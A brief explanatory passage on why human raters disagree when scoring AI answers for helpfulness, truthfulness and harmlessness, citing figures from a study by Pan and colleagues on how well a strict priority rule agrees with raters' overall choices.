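People can disagree even when the priorities are clear, because they can score the same criterion differently. Pan and colleagues used a dataset in which four people compared each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose the better answer overall. The researchers' strict rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6 per cent of 2,707 cases when applied to that person's own scores, and in 28.8 per cent when applied to the average scores of the other three people.
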